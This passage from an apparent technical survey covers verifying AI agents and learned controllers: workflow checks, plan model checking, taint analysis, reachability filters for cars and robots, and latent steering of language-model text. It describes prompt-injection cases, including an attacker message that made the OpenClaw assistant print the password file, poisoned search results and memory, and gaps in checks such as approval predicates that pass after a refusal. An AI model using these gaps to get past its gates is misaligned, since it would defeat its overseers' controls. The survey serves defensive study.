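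A separate check comes closer to R1. It removes all human steps from the graph and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. In the office workflow, deletion remains reachable through the urgent branch, and the check would report that path. But the check requires only one human step somewhere before the sensitive tool, so a workflow that lets the assistant go straight from one deletion to the next would pass with a single approval at the start.

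Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves and seeded with typical defects. Five had structural faults, such as a step with no exit, and ten had no human step. The tests show what the tool can detect, but not how common the defects are in real systems. In one workflow, the search found a missing review that ten random runs had not exposed. Speed is not a problem, because the largest product had 24 states and the structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

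Errors in the extracted graph are more serious. In LangGraph, the tool recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. A step called "manager_signoff" would count as a model call and cause a false alarm. A model call named "human_readable_summary" would presumably count as a human step, and the tool could then certify a workflow that has no human approval.

The analysis covers neither the text that the model produces inside a node nor the arguments of a tool call. The automaton's input includes only the tool's name, so approving file A and then deleting file B counts as correct behaviour. For an agent like Codex, which chooses freely among its tools, the graph has only a model node and a tool node, with edges in both directions. The search will then always report a violation of R1, as with the free choice of calls in the first section. The method can therefore prove order rules only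 where the developer has fixed the order.

### Plans that a model writes before acting

Some agents write the whole plan first, which gives a checker a graph even though no developer drew one. In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, one language model turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python before it reads anything untrusted. A second model, which has no tools, extracts data from emails and web pages when the program needs it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the program into a finite-state machine and passes it to the model checker nuXmv before any tool runs. At each loop, the machine can either repeat or exit, regardless of the actual loop condition. This keeps the machine finite and preserves possible violations, but the checker may also reject safe plans.

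In one CaMeLoT example, the plan reads a message channel, has the second model find Bob's email address in it, and sends a message to that address. The rule requires every recipient to come from a trusted source, and the channel is not one, so nuXmv returns the path to the third call, which sends the message. CaMeLoT then describes the path in words and asks the planning model for a repaired plan.

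Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, and for each rule a plan that breaks it. The checker caught all seven violations. One rule, which resembles R3, requires that every incident ticket the agent opens later be resolved or escalated. A gate cannot enforce this, but a checker that has the whole plan can reject one that never resolves or escalates the ticket. The proof shows only that the plan contains the required call, which may still fail when the plan runs.

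Another rule resembles R1 and allows the agent to isolate a computer only after approval. However, its predicate is true once the plan has called the tool that *requests* approval. The plan given as the safe example makes this call and then isolates the computer without checking the answer. Unless the request tool stops the plan after a refusal, the rule can hold even though the responsible team said no. The STAC run in the first section had the same weakness.

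Some rules cannot be checked before the run. CaMeL has 28 security policies for tools with side effects in AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks. CaMeLoT fully covers 22 of them. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, so CaMeL must still check them at runtime.

### Querying the model in every state

The two tools above check the program around the language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) includes the model's choices in the search. It starts from a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A policy picks one action per state, and fixing the policy turns the process into a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choice of action.

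Their program describes the starting state in a prompt, asks the language model for an action and extracts the action from the reply. It then adds every state to which that action can lead and repeats the procedure for each new one. When no new states appear, it passes the finished chain to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems that Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe in a tutorial. Storm computes p(s), the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. This is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for states from which no unsafe state is reachable. For all others it is the average over the next states, weighted by their probabilities:

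p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Solving these equations takes into account every run of the chain, including those too rare to appear in a test.

Gross and colleagues tried five small open models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, on three standard tasks and compared the models with networks trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

| Task and unsafe event | States reached by the language models | Probability, language models | Probability, trained network |
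|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | 6 to 11 | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 0 |
| Walker on slippery ice falls into water | 4 to 17 | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Stock trader goes bankrupt | 48 to 691 | 0 for three models, 0.15 for one, one timeout | 0 |

Mistral has the only perfect score on the ice, with a probability of exactly 0 of falling into a hole, but its safe success rate is also 0. The walker must get from the top left corner of a four-by-four grid to the bottom right, yet Mistral's chain has only four states and ten transitions. These counts match a policy that answers "up" in every cell, which makes the walker slide back and forth along the top row, where there are no holes, and never reach the goal.

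The calculation is exact only under four restrictions. First, the policy must have no memory, so each prompt contains the current state and nothing about how the run got there. An office assistant bases its choices on its whole transcript, so it may act differently in the same state on two occasions. Second, the model must give the same answer to the same prompt every time, which a fixed random seed ensures. Otherwise, one query per state would not determine the policy, and the checker would need the probability of each answer, which the software used for the tests did not provide. Third, each state must have a finite list of actions, which excludes writing an email in free text. Fourth, someone must supply the environment's transition probabilities. A board game's rules specify these, but nobody knows them for a customer's replies.

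The result also applies to the combination of the model, the prompt and the code that parses the replies. In the taxi task, one model gave two unusable answers, and rewording the prompt could change the chain for any of the models.

### Policies written as weights

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, November 2026), a follow-up, removes the need for a fixed seed. A language model writes the weights of a small neural network, and that network chooses the actions. The network does not change once it is written, so Storm checks the same network that later acts.

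A model can write such weights because simple networks can express exact rules. With relu(z) standing for the larger of z and 0, and f for a whole number such as the fuel level,

relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

equals 1 if f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. Further neurons combine these tests into rules such as "if the fuel is below 4 and the taxi is at the station, refuel". The language model receives the environment's description and the requirement, and writes the weights. It may then correct them using a list of states with their best actions. Storm checks the result, and if the requirement fails, the model gets the computed probability and examples of the network's choices and tries again.

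Gross ran this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on the ice task, the stock market task and a transport task in which a taxi must complete two jobs. In all 18 runs, the first network reached the best probability any policy can achieve. The largest of these environments had 14,551 states, compared with 691 in the largest chain of the earlier paper. The networks are tiny, with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The environments are public, so the language models' training data may have included solutions.

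A policy's accuracy over all states is a poor guide to its trajectories. In one run, the taxi had to finish both jobs without ever having less than four units of fuel while carrying a passenger. The first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose a best action in only 37.9% of the states. Correcting it against the list raised that share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored the probability to 1. Such reversals are possible because errors matter only in states the policy visits, and a single wrong choice on a route it always takes can make every trajectory fail.

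The proofs also cover only what the model includes. Gross took the six networks written for two jobs and used Storm to check them on three. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The earlier proofs were still correct, but they didn't cover what happens after the second job.

### How quickly the states multiply

An office assistant can encounter far more than 14,551 states. Its choices depend on the transcript, and 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) treats the transcript as unbounded and replaces it with a short list of predicates, such as "the agent can write files" or "an irreversible call has taken place".

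This kind of abstraction makes the number of states finite, but each new predicate can double it. Twenty predicates have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Querying the language model is more of a bottleneck than the search. In the stock-market task, the slowest model to finish took about one second per state. At that rate, querying a model once for each combination would take 12 days with twenty predicates and 34 years with thirty. These are upper limits, because many combinations may be unreachable. Symbolic checkers such as nuXmv can handle many more states because they represent whole sets of states as formulas. But they also require the transition rules as formulas, and nobody has a usable formula for a language model's choices.

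The other difficulty is that two transcripts can agree on all twenty predicates and still lead the model to different actions, for instance because one of them contains a planted instruction. One query per combination then fails to capture the policy, and more computing power would not help. Baheri and Wei avoid this by allowing the model to take any permitted action in any state and computing the worst case. They still assume that the environment's response depends only on the predicates and the action. If the predicates record that the assistant may delete files but not which folder it is in, the analysis can't determine the effect of "delete everything here", and its result may be wrong. They also estimate the transition probabilities from logs, which adds statistical error.

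An engineer therefore has to choose between querying the model and assuming it could take any action. Querying gives a result about that particular model, but works only for small tasks without memory. Assuming any action is possible covers every model and scales better, but a gate or a fixed workflow must then enforce rules like R1.

### Following data through a model call

R4 (no personal data to unapproved recipients) depends on where information goes, which the order of calls may not reveal. Programmers have long used taint analysis for such questions. It marks data from a chosen source and traces it through the program's code to check whether it can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. When the data enters a function, the analysis uses the function's code, or a summary of it, to determine which inputs affect the output.

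A call to a language model has no such code to read. The program inserts a value into a prompt and gets text back. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep do not treat the returned text as a source, so they lose track of any data flow that passes through the model. In one real flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, an attacker's message contained a command that prints the password file. The program put the message into a prompt, the model turned it into a tool call, and the program ran the call.

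*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways ordinary tracking can miss information flowing through a model. The model may paraphrase, so that a patient's record reappears in a report that shares no sentences with it. A poisoned search result may change which tool the model calls while leaving no trace in the data it sends. The agent may also store a text in its memory and use it days later, in a session whose log does not contain the original source.

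Xu and colleagues built the missing summary from observed data. They collected 8,119 pairs of an inserted value and the resulting output from real Python programs, and sorted them using 25 labels, such as "fragment copy", "translation", "binary decision" and "ignored". Four of the labels mean that the value does not pass into the output. The analysis drops values that have only these labels, which happened for 7% of the pairs. For the rest, a second step checks whether the output can reach the dangerous operation.

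The test used 353 combinations of an inserted value and a dangerous operation. Human reviewers had judged that an attacker who controls the value could reach the operation in 110 of them. Treating every output as contaminated finds all 110, but only 31% of its alarms are correct. The new method raised this share to 72.5% and found 93.6% of the 110, missing about seven. The paper's error analysis lists 17 misses, which doesn't fit that figure. The method also flagged six real flaws in OpenClaw and raised no alarm on the repaired versions.

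Xu and colleagues call the method sound relative to its labels. This is much weaker than soundness in the sense used for gates, because the labels describe how a model responded to particular inputs. After the OpenClaw repairs, the model ignored the planted text in five cases and refused to follow it in the sixth, so the analysis counted the route as closed. A differently worded attack or a new version of the model might reopen it. The method is better for helping developers decide where to look first than for proving that an attack is impossible. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) extends this kind of code analysis to 67 real agent repositories and includes dependencies that run through memory, plans and other agents' messages.

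The tests concerned input that an attacker controls. For R4, the source would be personal data and the dangerous operation would be an outgoing message. Xu and colleagues did not measure how well their labels work in that case.

A stricter approach needs no labels. CaMeLoT treats everything the second model extracts as contaminated, regardless of content. CaMeL fixes the plan before that model reads anything, so a poisoned page cannot add a tool call. The same approach to secrets would mark every output of a model as secret once the model has read a salary file. This would prevent leaks through paraphrase, but it would also prevent the assistant from writing to anyone outside the approved list, even to confirm a lunch appointment.

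## Reachable sets for physical systems and for a model's internal states

When a gate blocks one of the office assistant's transfers, the money stays where it is, but a car heading for an obstacle keeps moving whatever its software refuses to do. Control engineers use reachability analysis to find the states from which a collision is unavoidable, so that a filter can intervene while the brakes can still help. If they have equations for the motion, the result can be a proof. Several recent papers apply the same mathematics to the internal states of learned models. Nobody has such equations for those states, so the result is closer to a forecast.

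### Stopping distances as reachable sets

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes engage 0.5 s after the command. It covers 10 m during the delay. Braking from speed v with constant deceleration a takes another v²/(2a), which is 33.3 m at 6 m/s², so the car needs 43.3 m to stop. If the road might be wet and the braking as weak as 5 m/s², it needs 50 m. If the obstacle is 45 m away when the command is given, a check based on the nominal brakes passes with 1.7 m to spare, while a worst-case check fails by 5 m.

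The forward reachable set contains every state the car can reach from its starting state, each a position and a speed. Two seconds after the brakes engage, the car has travelled between 38 and 40 m and is still moving at 8 to 10 m/s. It stops between 43.3 and 50 m, a range that includes the obstacle at 45 m.

The backward reachable set starts from the collision and contains every state from which the car may be unable to avoid it. If braking can be as weak as 5 m/s², these are the states in which the gap is shorter than 0.5v + v²/10. At a gap of 45 m, the car is in this set if its speed is above about 18.9 m/s. An engineer can compute the set in advance, so the car only has to look up whether its current state belongs to it.

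Hamilton-Jacobi reachability describes the backward set by a value function. Let ℓ(s) be the margin by which a state s avoids failure, which for the car is the distance to the obstacle, counted as negative beyond it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the usual definition, which in simplified notation is:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over all future times t of ℓ(sₜ)).

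This is the smallest margin that will occur if the system acts as well as it can from now on. For the car, that means braking at once. The margin is smallest when the car stops, so V is the gap minus the stopping distance. At 45 m, V is +1.7 m with nominal brakes and −5 m with weak ones. The car can still avoid the collision if V is positive, but not if it is negative. To account for disturbances such as a wet road, the definition also takes the minimum over them, as in the two-aircraft example in the first section.

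Computing V directly would require a search over all policies and all future times. The following equation reduces this to one step, with f(s, a) for the state that follows s after action a:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }.

The smallest margin occurs either now or later, and the best action makes the later minimum as large as possible.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a common way to turn this function into a safety filter. The ordinary driving program stays in control as long as V is positive. When V is about to reach zero, the filter switches to the action with the highest value, here full braking. Engineers usually switch slightly above zero to allow for numerical errors and delays. Fighter aircraft already use a filter based on a similar idea, which a later section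 covers. The proof works by induction, like the one for R2's running total. The car starts in a state with a positive value, and at every step either the driving program or the fallback keeps the value positive. The proof assumes the equations describe the car correctly, including its worst brakes.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) contrasts this kind of lookahead with many guardrails for language models, which check one step at a time and may detect an unsafe outcome only after the model has committed to it. Suppose the office account holds €1,000, the bank will automatically take €800 for rent tomorrow, and no income can arrive before then. Buying a €300 printer would not overdraw the account today, but it would leave the account €100 short tomorrow. The purchase changes V from +€200 to −€100, so a filter would block it.

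R1 and R2 don't need this lookahead, because only actions that the gate can refuse can break them. Lookahead matters when the violation is caused by something the gate can't control, such as the rent payment or the clock in Basin and colleagues' theory. It sacrifices some transparency. If a customer's payment might arrive before the rent goes out, a worst-case filter refuses the printer even on days when the payment does arrive.

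### Why tools compute sets that are too large

A car that changes gear is a hybrid system because it combines continuous motion with sudden switches. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can decide whether the system can ever reach a given state. The standard proof uses two-counter machines, which were also used in Ray's result about rule sets. A continuous variable can store the counter value n as 2⁻ⁿ, so halving the variable adds one to the counter, doubling it subtracts one, and the counter is zero exactly when the variable equals 1. With two such variables and enough switches, a hybrid system can imitate a two-counter machine, so the question is undecidable for the same reason as the one about rule sets. The construction needs unlimited precision, which no real car has, and some restricted classes of hybrid system are decidable. But even for a fixed period without switches, nonlinear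 equations of motion rarely have a solution that one can write down.

Tools therefore enclose the true set in a simple shape. For the car two seconds into braking, the simplest choice is a box with positions from 38 to 40 m and speeds from 8 to 10 m/s. The box includes the state of 38 m and 10 m/s, which the car cannot reach with these brakes. The next step of the computation starts from the whole box, including the impossible states, so the overestimate can grow with each step until the result is useless.

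### Neural networks as controllers

Many controllers are now neural networks trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating another controller. The network's equations are known exactly, but there are many of them. In a network of ReLU neurons, each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on. Reluplex, a tool that Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, searched through these cases with a solver for linear constraints, splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. It proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. In the worst case, such a search has to cover 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the verification problem is NP-complete.

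Most current tools use bound propagation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network. The previous section used relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c) to test whether a fuel level f is at least c. Take c = 4 and let f lie anywhere between 3 and 5. Then relu(f − 3) lies between 0 and 2, and relu(f − 4) between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges gives an output between −1 and 2, although the true output stays between 0 and 1. The computed range is too wide because the subtraction ignores that both terms depend on f.

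A better method, CROWN, bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines and keeps f in the formula. On this range, relu(f − 4) lies between f − 4 and (f − 3)/2. Therefore f − 3 − relu(f − 4) is at least (f − 3)/2 and at most 1, so the computed range is exactly 0 to 1. In larger networks the computed range is still somewhat too wide, and tools narrow it by splitting the set of inputs into smaller pieces.

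A tool checks a controller one control period at a time. It starts with a set of states, bounds the network's commands, computes where those commands can take the vehicle in that period, and repeats this from the enlarged set. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results of an annual friendly competition for such tools. In one of the 12 benchmarks, which resembles the braking example, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car following another that suddenly slows down. The tool must prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for 5 seconds, or 50 control periods. All four tools proved this in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

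Some benchmarks have several variants, and not every tool attempted all of them:

| Tool | Variants attempted | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

(For one immrax case, attitude control, the competition report's table says "disproved" and its text says "verified".)

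The disproved cases are also useful. In several variants of an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the tools found starting conditions from which the network's advice leads to a near miss. No tool solved a spacecraft docking benchmark for its full set of starting conditions. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew too large to prove anything.

How a network was trained affects how easily a tool can check it. One benchmark has two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA needed 412 seconds to check the one with standard training, which uses single points, and 2.3 seconds to check the one trained on whole sets of states. The result can also depend on the timing a tool assumes. Three tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into the required range, while Immrax disproved it. Both answers are correct for the models used,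 because Immrax models a network that reacts continuously, whereas the benchmark's network updates its command every 0.05 s.

Each of these networks has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to verify a quadrotor controller with three layers of 64 neurons, after dividing the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. Language models have billions of parameters, so for now engineers who want a proof have to check the model's decisions rather than the model itself.

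### Driving decisions from a language model

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, do this for automated driving. Their system describes the traffic situation in words and asks a language model for a ranked list of three manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre combines a choice of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane (stay, left or right). SANDRA translates each one into temporal logic. For example, "accelerate and stay in lane" becomes

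G(acceleration > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ G(in current lane).

SANDRA can also add formal traffic rules. The safe-distance rule uses the stopping formula from above and subtracts the distance the car ahead needs to stop. SANDRA then computes which states the car can reach while obeying the formula and avoiding the space that other vehicles may occupy. If this set becomes empty at any step, the manoeuvre is impossible, and SANDRA tries the next one on the list. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan that SANDRA computes in parallel, such as braking to a standstill.

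In one urban scenario, the user asked the car to "drive faster", and OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right lane first. The set of safe states for this manoeuvre shrank and was empty after 2.4 seconds, because the car ahead blocked the way. The second suggestion, to change lanes at the same speed, also failed. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed. When Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules, the third suggestion failed too, and the car braked to a stop.

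The tests took place in a highway simulator, with 30 runs per setting (ten starting situations, three times each). The baseline was DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93% | 53% | 77% |
| SANDRA, other cars do what is most likely | 83% | 73% | 83% |
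| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| SANDRA, other cars may do anything the model allows | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In lighter traffic, SANDRA without traffic rules had more collisions than DiLu when SANDRA's predictions assumed that other cars would keep their speed. A reachable set computed from that assumption does not protect against a driver who brakes. With worst-case predictions, SANDRA had no collisions, with or without traffic rules. Adding the rules raised the share of fail-safe steps from 4–8% to about 26%, and the car covered less distance. It still broke the safe-distance rule in some steps, partly because many runs began with the cars too close together.

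An over-approximated reachable set can prove that a car avoids all collisions, but SANDRA uses the set to check whether any safe trajectory exists. Over-approximation may leave states in the set even when the true set is empty. An empty set therefore rules out a manoeuvre, but a non-empty one doesn't prove that the car can carry it out. The safety guarantee has to come from the fail-safe plan, which is a concrete trajectory. Lin and colleagues cite an inductive proof from earlier work that such a plan is always available, provided that other road users stay within the assumed traffic rules and physical limits. The simulator has no emergency manoeuvre, so they used a harder version of the ordinary braking command instead of the plan.

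The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer. Checking all 12 combinations without a language model would have been faster than waiting for that answer. The model's role is to choose sensibly among the safe options, and the proof doesn't depend on how well it chooses.

### Failures that nobody can write down as equations

SANDRA can use equations because a car's motion is simple and a collision is easy to define. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any, and no one has a usable formula for how sweets move in a soft bag. They therefore trained a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change it. A second network, trained on images that people labelled as safe or as failures, supplies the margin ℓ. Reinforcement learning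 then approximates the value function using trajectories that the world model generates, so learning it requires no more real spills.

They first tested the method on a simulated car, for which they could also compute the exact solution. From 250 starting states in which the exact controller avoids the obstacle, the learned one avoided it in 240. It collided in the other ten, even though the problem has only three state variables. In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. In one unsafe sequence, it predicted at step 14 that the blocks would fall, and they weren't down until step 28.

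On the real robot, a deliberately poor lifting policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer and have different contents. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder captured the similarity between the bags, but the world model had never learned how the new ones move. They state that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances", because errors in the world model, the failure classifier and the value function can combine. A new type of failure also requires a new value function, although *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that lets the user specify the outcome to avoid with an image.

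Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the approach to language-model agents in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. They point out that refusing to act can cause harm, such as when an agent stops steering a car near an obstacle. Their filter therefore learns a replacement action as well as a warning. In their shopping example, the margin is the user's bank balance minus a month's living costs. They report that the filter kept agents away from collisions and bankruptcy without reducing task performance. Measuring failure by a bank balance avoids the errors a classifier could make in judging it, but the value function is still an estimate of where the agent's choices will lead.

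### Steering a language model's text

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat the writing of a text as the motion of a dynamical system. The state zₜ is the list of numbers that the model's 20th layer computes for the latest token. They assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, so that nothing is left to chance. Failure means offensive language. For the margin they use an existing classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, that estimates the probability c that a text is offensive:

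ℓ(zₜ) = 0.5 − c(text so far).

The value function is the lowest margin from the current token t to the last token T:

V(zₜ) = min of ℓ(zₜ), ℓ(zₜ₊₁), …, ℓ(z_T).

Unlike the car's value function, this one has no maximum over actions. A negative value therefore means that the text will become offensive if nobody intervenes, but intervention might still prevent it.

Karnik and Bansal approximate V with a small network. They train it on prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, together with the language models' own responses and the classifier's scores. One version learns the lowest score along each response, working backwards by a rule like the one-step equation above. A simpler version learns only the score of the finished text. While the language model writes, a filter computes V at each token. If V falls to a threshold, the filter tries random changes to zₜ within a fixed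 distance and applies the one with the highest V.

They tested five open models on three benchmarks, BeaverTails, RealToxicity and UltraSafety. For Llama2-7b, the first version flagged 98.5% of the responses that became offensive, but also 25% of those that didn't. About 14% of this model's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. If the same error rates hold there, only about 39% of the alarms would be correct. Averaged over the benchmarks, the first correct warning came between the 7th and the 12th token, depending on the model.

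The steering results below are for the same version. The first column covers only prompts that led to an offensive response without steering, and the other two cover all prompts.

| Model | Offensive responses that steering made inoffensive | Inoffensive overall, without steering | Inoffensive overall, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
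| Ministral-8B | 69% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

On average, this is clearly better than the two earlier steering methods compared, neither of which got above 50% in the first column for any model. The method added little computing time but made the responses somewhat less relevant to the prompts. One inoffensive but nonsensical steered response asks how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

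According to the paper, a harmful completion is inevitable once V is zero or less. This is true of the exact value function, but the trained network only estimates that function, and a quarter of Llama2-7b's harmless responses triggered the alarm. Unlike a reachability tool for a car, whose computed set always contains the true reachable set, a trained network can err in either direction, and nothing in its training limits the error on text it hasn't seen.

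The margin is also uncertain because the same tweet classifier defines failure, supplies the training labels and scores the final results. Harmful text that it classifies as polite, which could include politely worded instructions for a crime, therefore counts as a success in both training and evaluation. Karnik and Bansal say their tests don't cover misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or jailbreaks.

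The choice of state leaves the same gap as the predicates in the previous section. A language model's next token depends on the whole text so far, but zₜ describes only one layer's output for the latest token, so no function of zₜ could always give the right answer.

Steering needs a more accurate network than monitoring does, because the filter searches for the change that the network scores highest, which favours states whose scores are too high. For Qwen2-1.5B, the search allowed changes of length up to 100, although the longest state vector the paper reports for this model has length 80. Much of the search therefore covered states that no real text had produced, where there is little reason to trust the network's scores.

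### Calibrating a learned filter

Measuring a filter's errors can partly make up for the missing proof. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast as the model expected. With earlier latent filters, the car hit the obstacle. One of these filters compares the predictions of several networks and becomes cautious when they disagree, but here they all made the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later, then assumes the worst value within a radius that grows with the recent errors. It steered the car away in time.

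They also prove a bound. With high probability, the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ),

where α is the target share, α_traj a tolerance from the calibration runs, λ the speed of adaptation and T the number of steps. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the last term is 0.19 for a run of 100 steps, so the bound allows errors outside the radius on at least 29 of them. It also concerns prediction errors and not collisions. A single bad step close to the obstacle may be enough for a crash, and the value function that the filter consults is still a learned one.

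In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) directly bound the probability that the filter accepts a dangerous action. They collect n actions that are known to lead to failure, keep them out of the training data, and have the filter give each a danger score. To accept at most a share δ of dangerous actions, they sort the scores and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 dangerous actions and δ = 5%, this is the fifth smallest, and the filter refuses every action that scores at least as high. A new dangerous action then gets through with a probability of at most 5%, even if the score is a poor measure of danger. The bound assumes that the new action comes from the same distribution as the 99, which would be false if a filter calibrated on Skittles were used on a bag of M&M's.

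A poor score leads to more refusals of safe actions, and sometimes no better score is possible. If the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, any filter that receives only this state and the action must make the same decision in both. Mootz and colleagues group similar states and actions into cells and measure the share of safe actions that are in a cell with a dangerous one. If 8 of 100 safe actions are in such cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse those 8 to stop every dangerous action in the data. In a visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the smallest share of the three designs they compared. At the same δ, its filter refused the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals.

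The 5% bound applies to each dangerous proposal separately. If a robot's ordinary policy makes 20 such proposals in a run, the bounds add up to 100%, which is not a useful limit for the whole run. Baheri and Wei's reachability analysis on a finite abstraction bounds the probability for a whole run.

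## Probability bounds computed from logs

Most companies that run agents keep logs of each tool call, the situation in which the agent made it and the result. With enough of these records, one can estimate how often each call leads to each result, and then compute the probability that a run ends in harm. It is harder to allow for results that the logs don't contain. An archive tool that has moved files correctly 10,000 times may still erase one. Baheri and Wei derive a bound that allows for such results and holds for any language model behind the gate. Other tools learn similar models from logs, but their published estimates lack a bound of this kind.

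### What the bound assumes

In Baheri and Wei's abstraction of the transcript, a state is one combination of the predicates' values. An action is a type of tool call, and a special action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the run. The gate has a list of permitted actions for each state, which always includes HALT. The bound rests on four assumptions:

- Markov assumption: once the current state and the action are known, nothing earlier in the transcript affects the probabilities of the next state.
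- Permanent harm: a run that has entered an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- Safe stop: HALT leads to a safe end from every state that is not already unsafe.
- Independence from the model: the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model chose it.

The assumption that harm is permanent is mostly a bookkeeping convention, since the bound concerns whether harm ever occurs. An office assistant can plausibly stop safely, though stopping between two linked transfers could itself cause trouble. A file system's response doesn't depend on the model, since it treats a delete command the same way whichever model issues it, provided that the action type records every argument that matters for safety, such as the folder. Independence from the model is less certain when people are part of the environment. If a new model writes more persuasive requests, the user may approve deletions more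 often than in the logs.

The engineer must also list, for each state and action, every state that could follow, but doesn't need to give probabilities. Adding states that can't follow only makes the bound looser, but leaving out one that can follow makes it invalid.

### The worst model and the worst probabilities

Suppose for now that the transition probabilities P are known. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within the next k calls, starting from state s. Then

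Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′.

V is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a halt, and V₀ is 0 in every other state. Storm solved an equation of the same form for Gross and colleagues' policies, but there the language model had already fixed the action in each state. Here the maximum selects the most dangerous permitted action at every step. No model can have a higher probability of reaching an unsafe state, even if it remembers the entire transcript, chooses at random or is trying to cause harm, because under the Markov assumption the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

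In practice, P has to be estimated from the logs, separately for each pair of a state and an action. Baheri and Wei choose a number n for each pair before they look at any data, then use exactly the first n recorded results and discard the rest. They do this because the number of times an agent visits a pair depends on what happened earlier in the run, so a standard confidence bound may be wrong if it uses the count from the logs. If a pair has fewer than n results, the method allows any probabilities for the states on the engineer's list.

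For the other pairs, the true probabilities lie close to the observed frequencies. Adding up the absolute differences over all next states gives a distance of at most

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) ),

where m is the number of possible next states, R is the number of pairs and 1 − δ is the confidence that this holds for all pairs at once. With two possible next states, 96 pairs and 95% confidence, the logarithm is ln(2 × 96 / 0.05) = 8.25. The radius β is then about 0.128 for 1,000 observations and 0.041 for 10,000.

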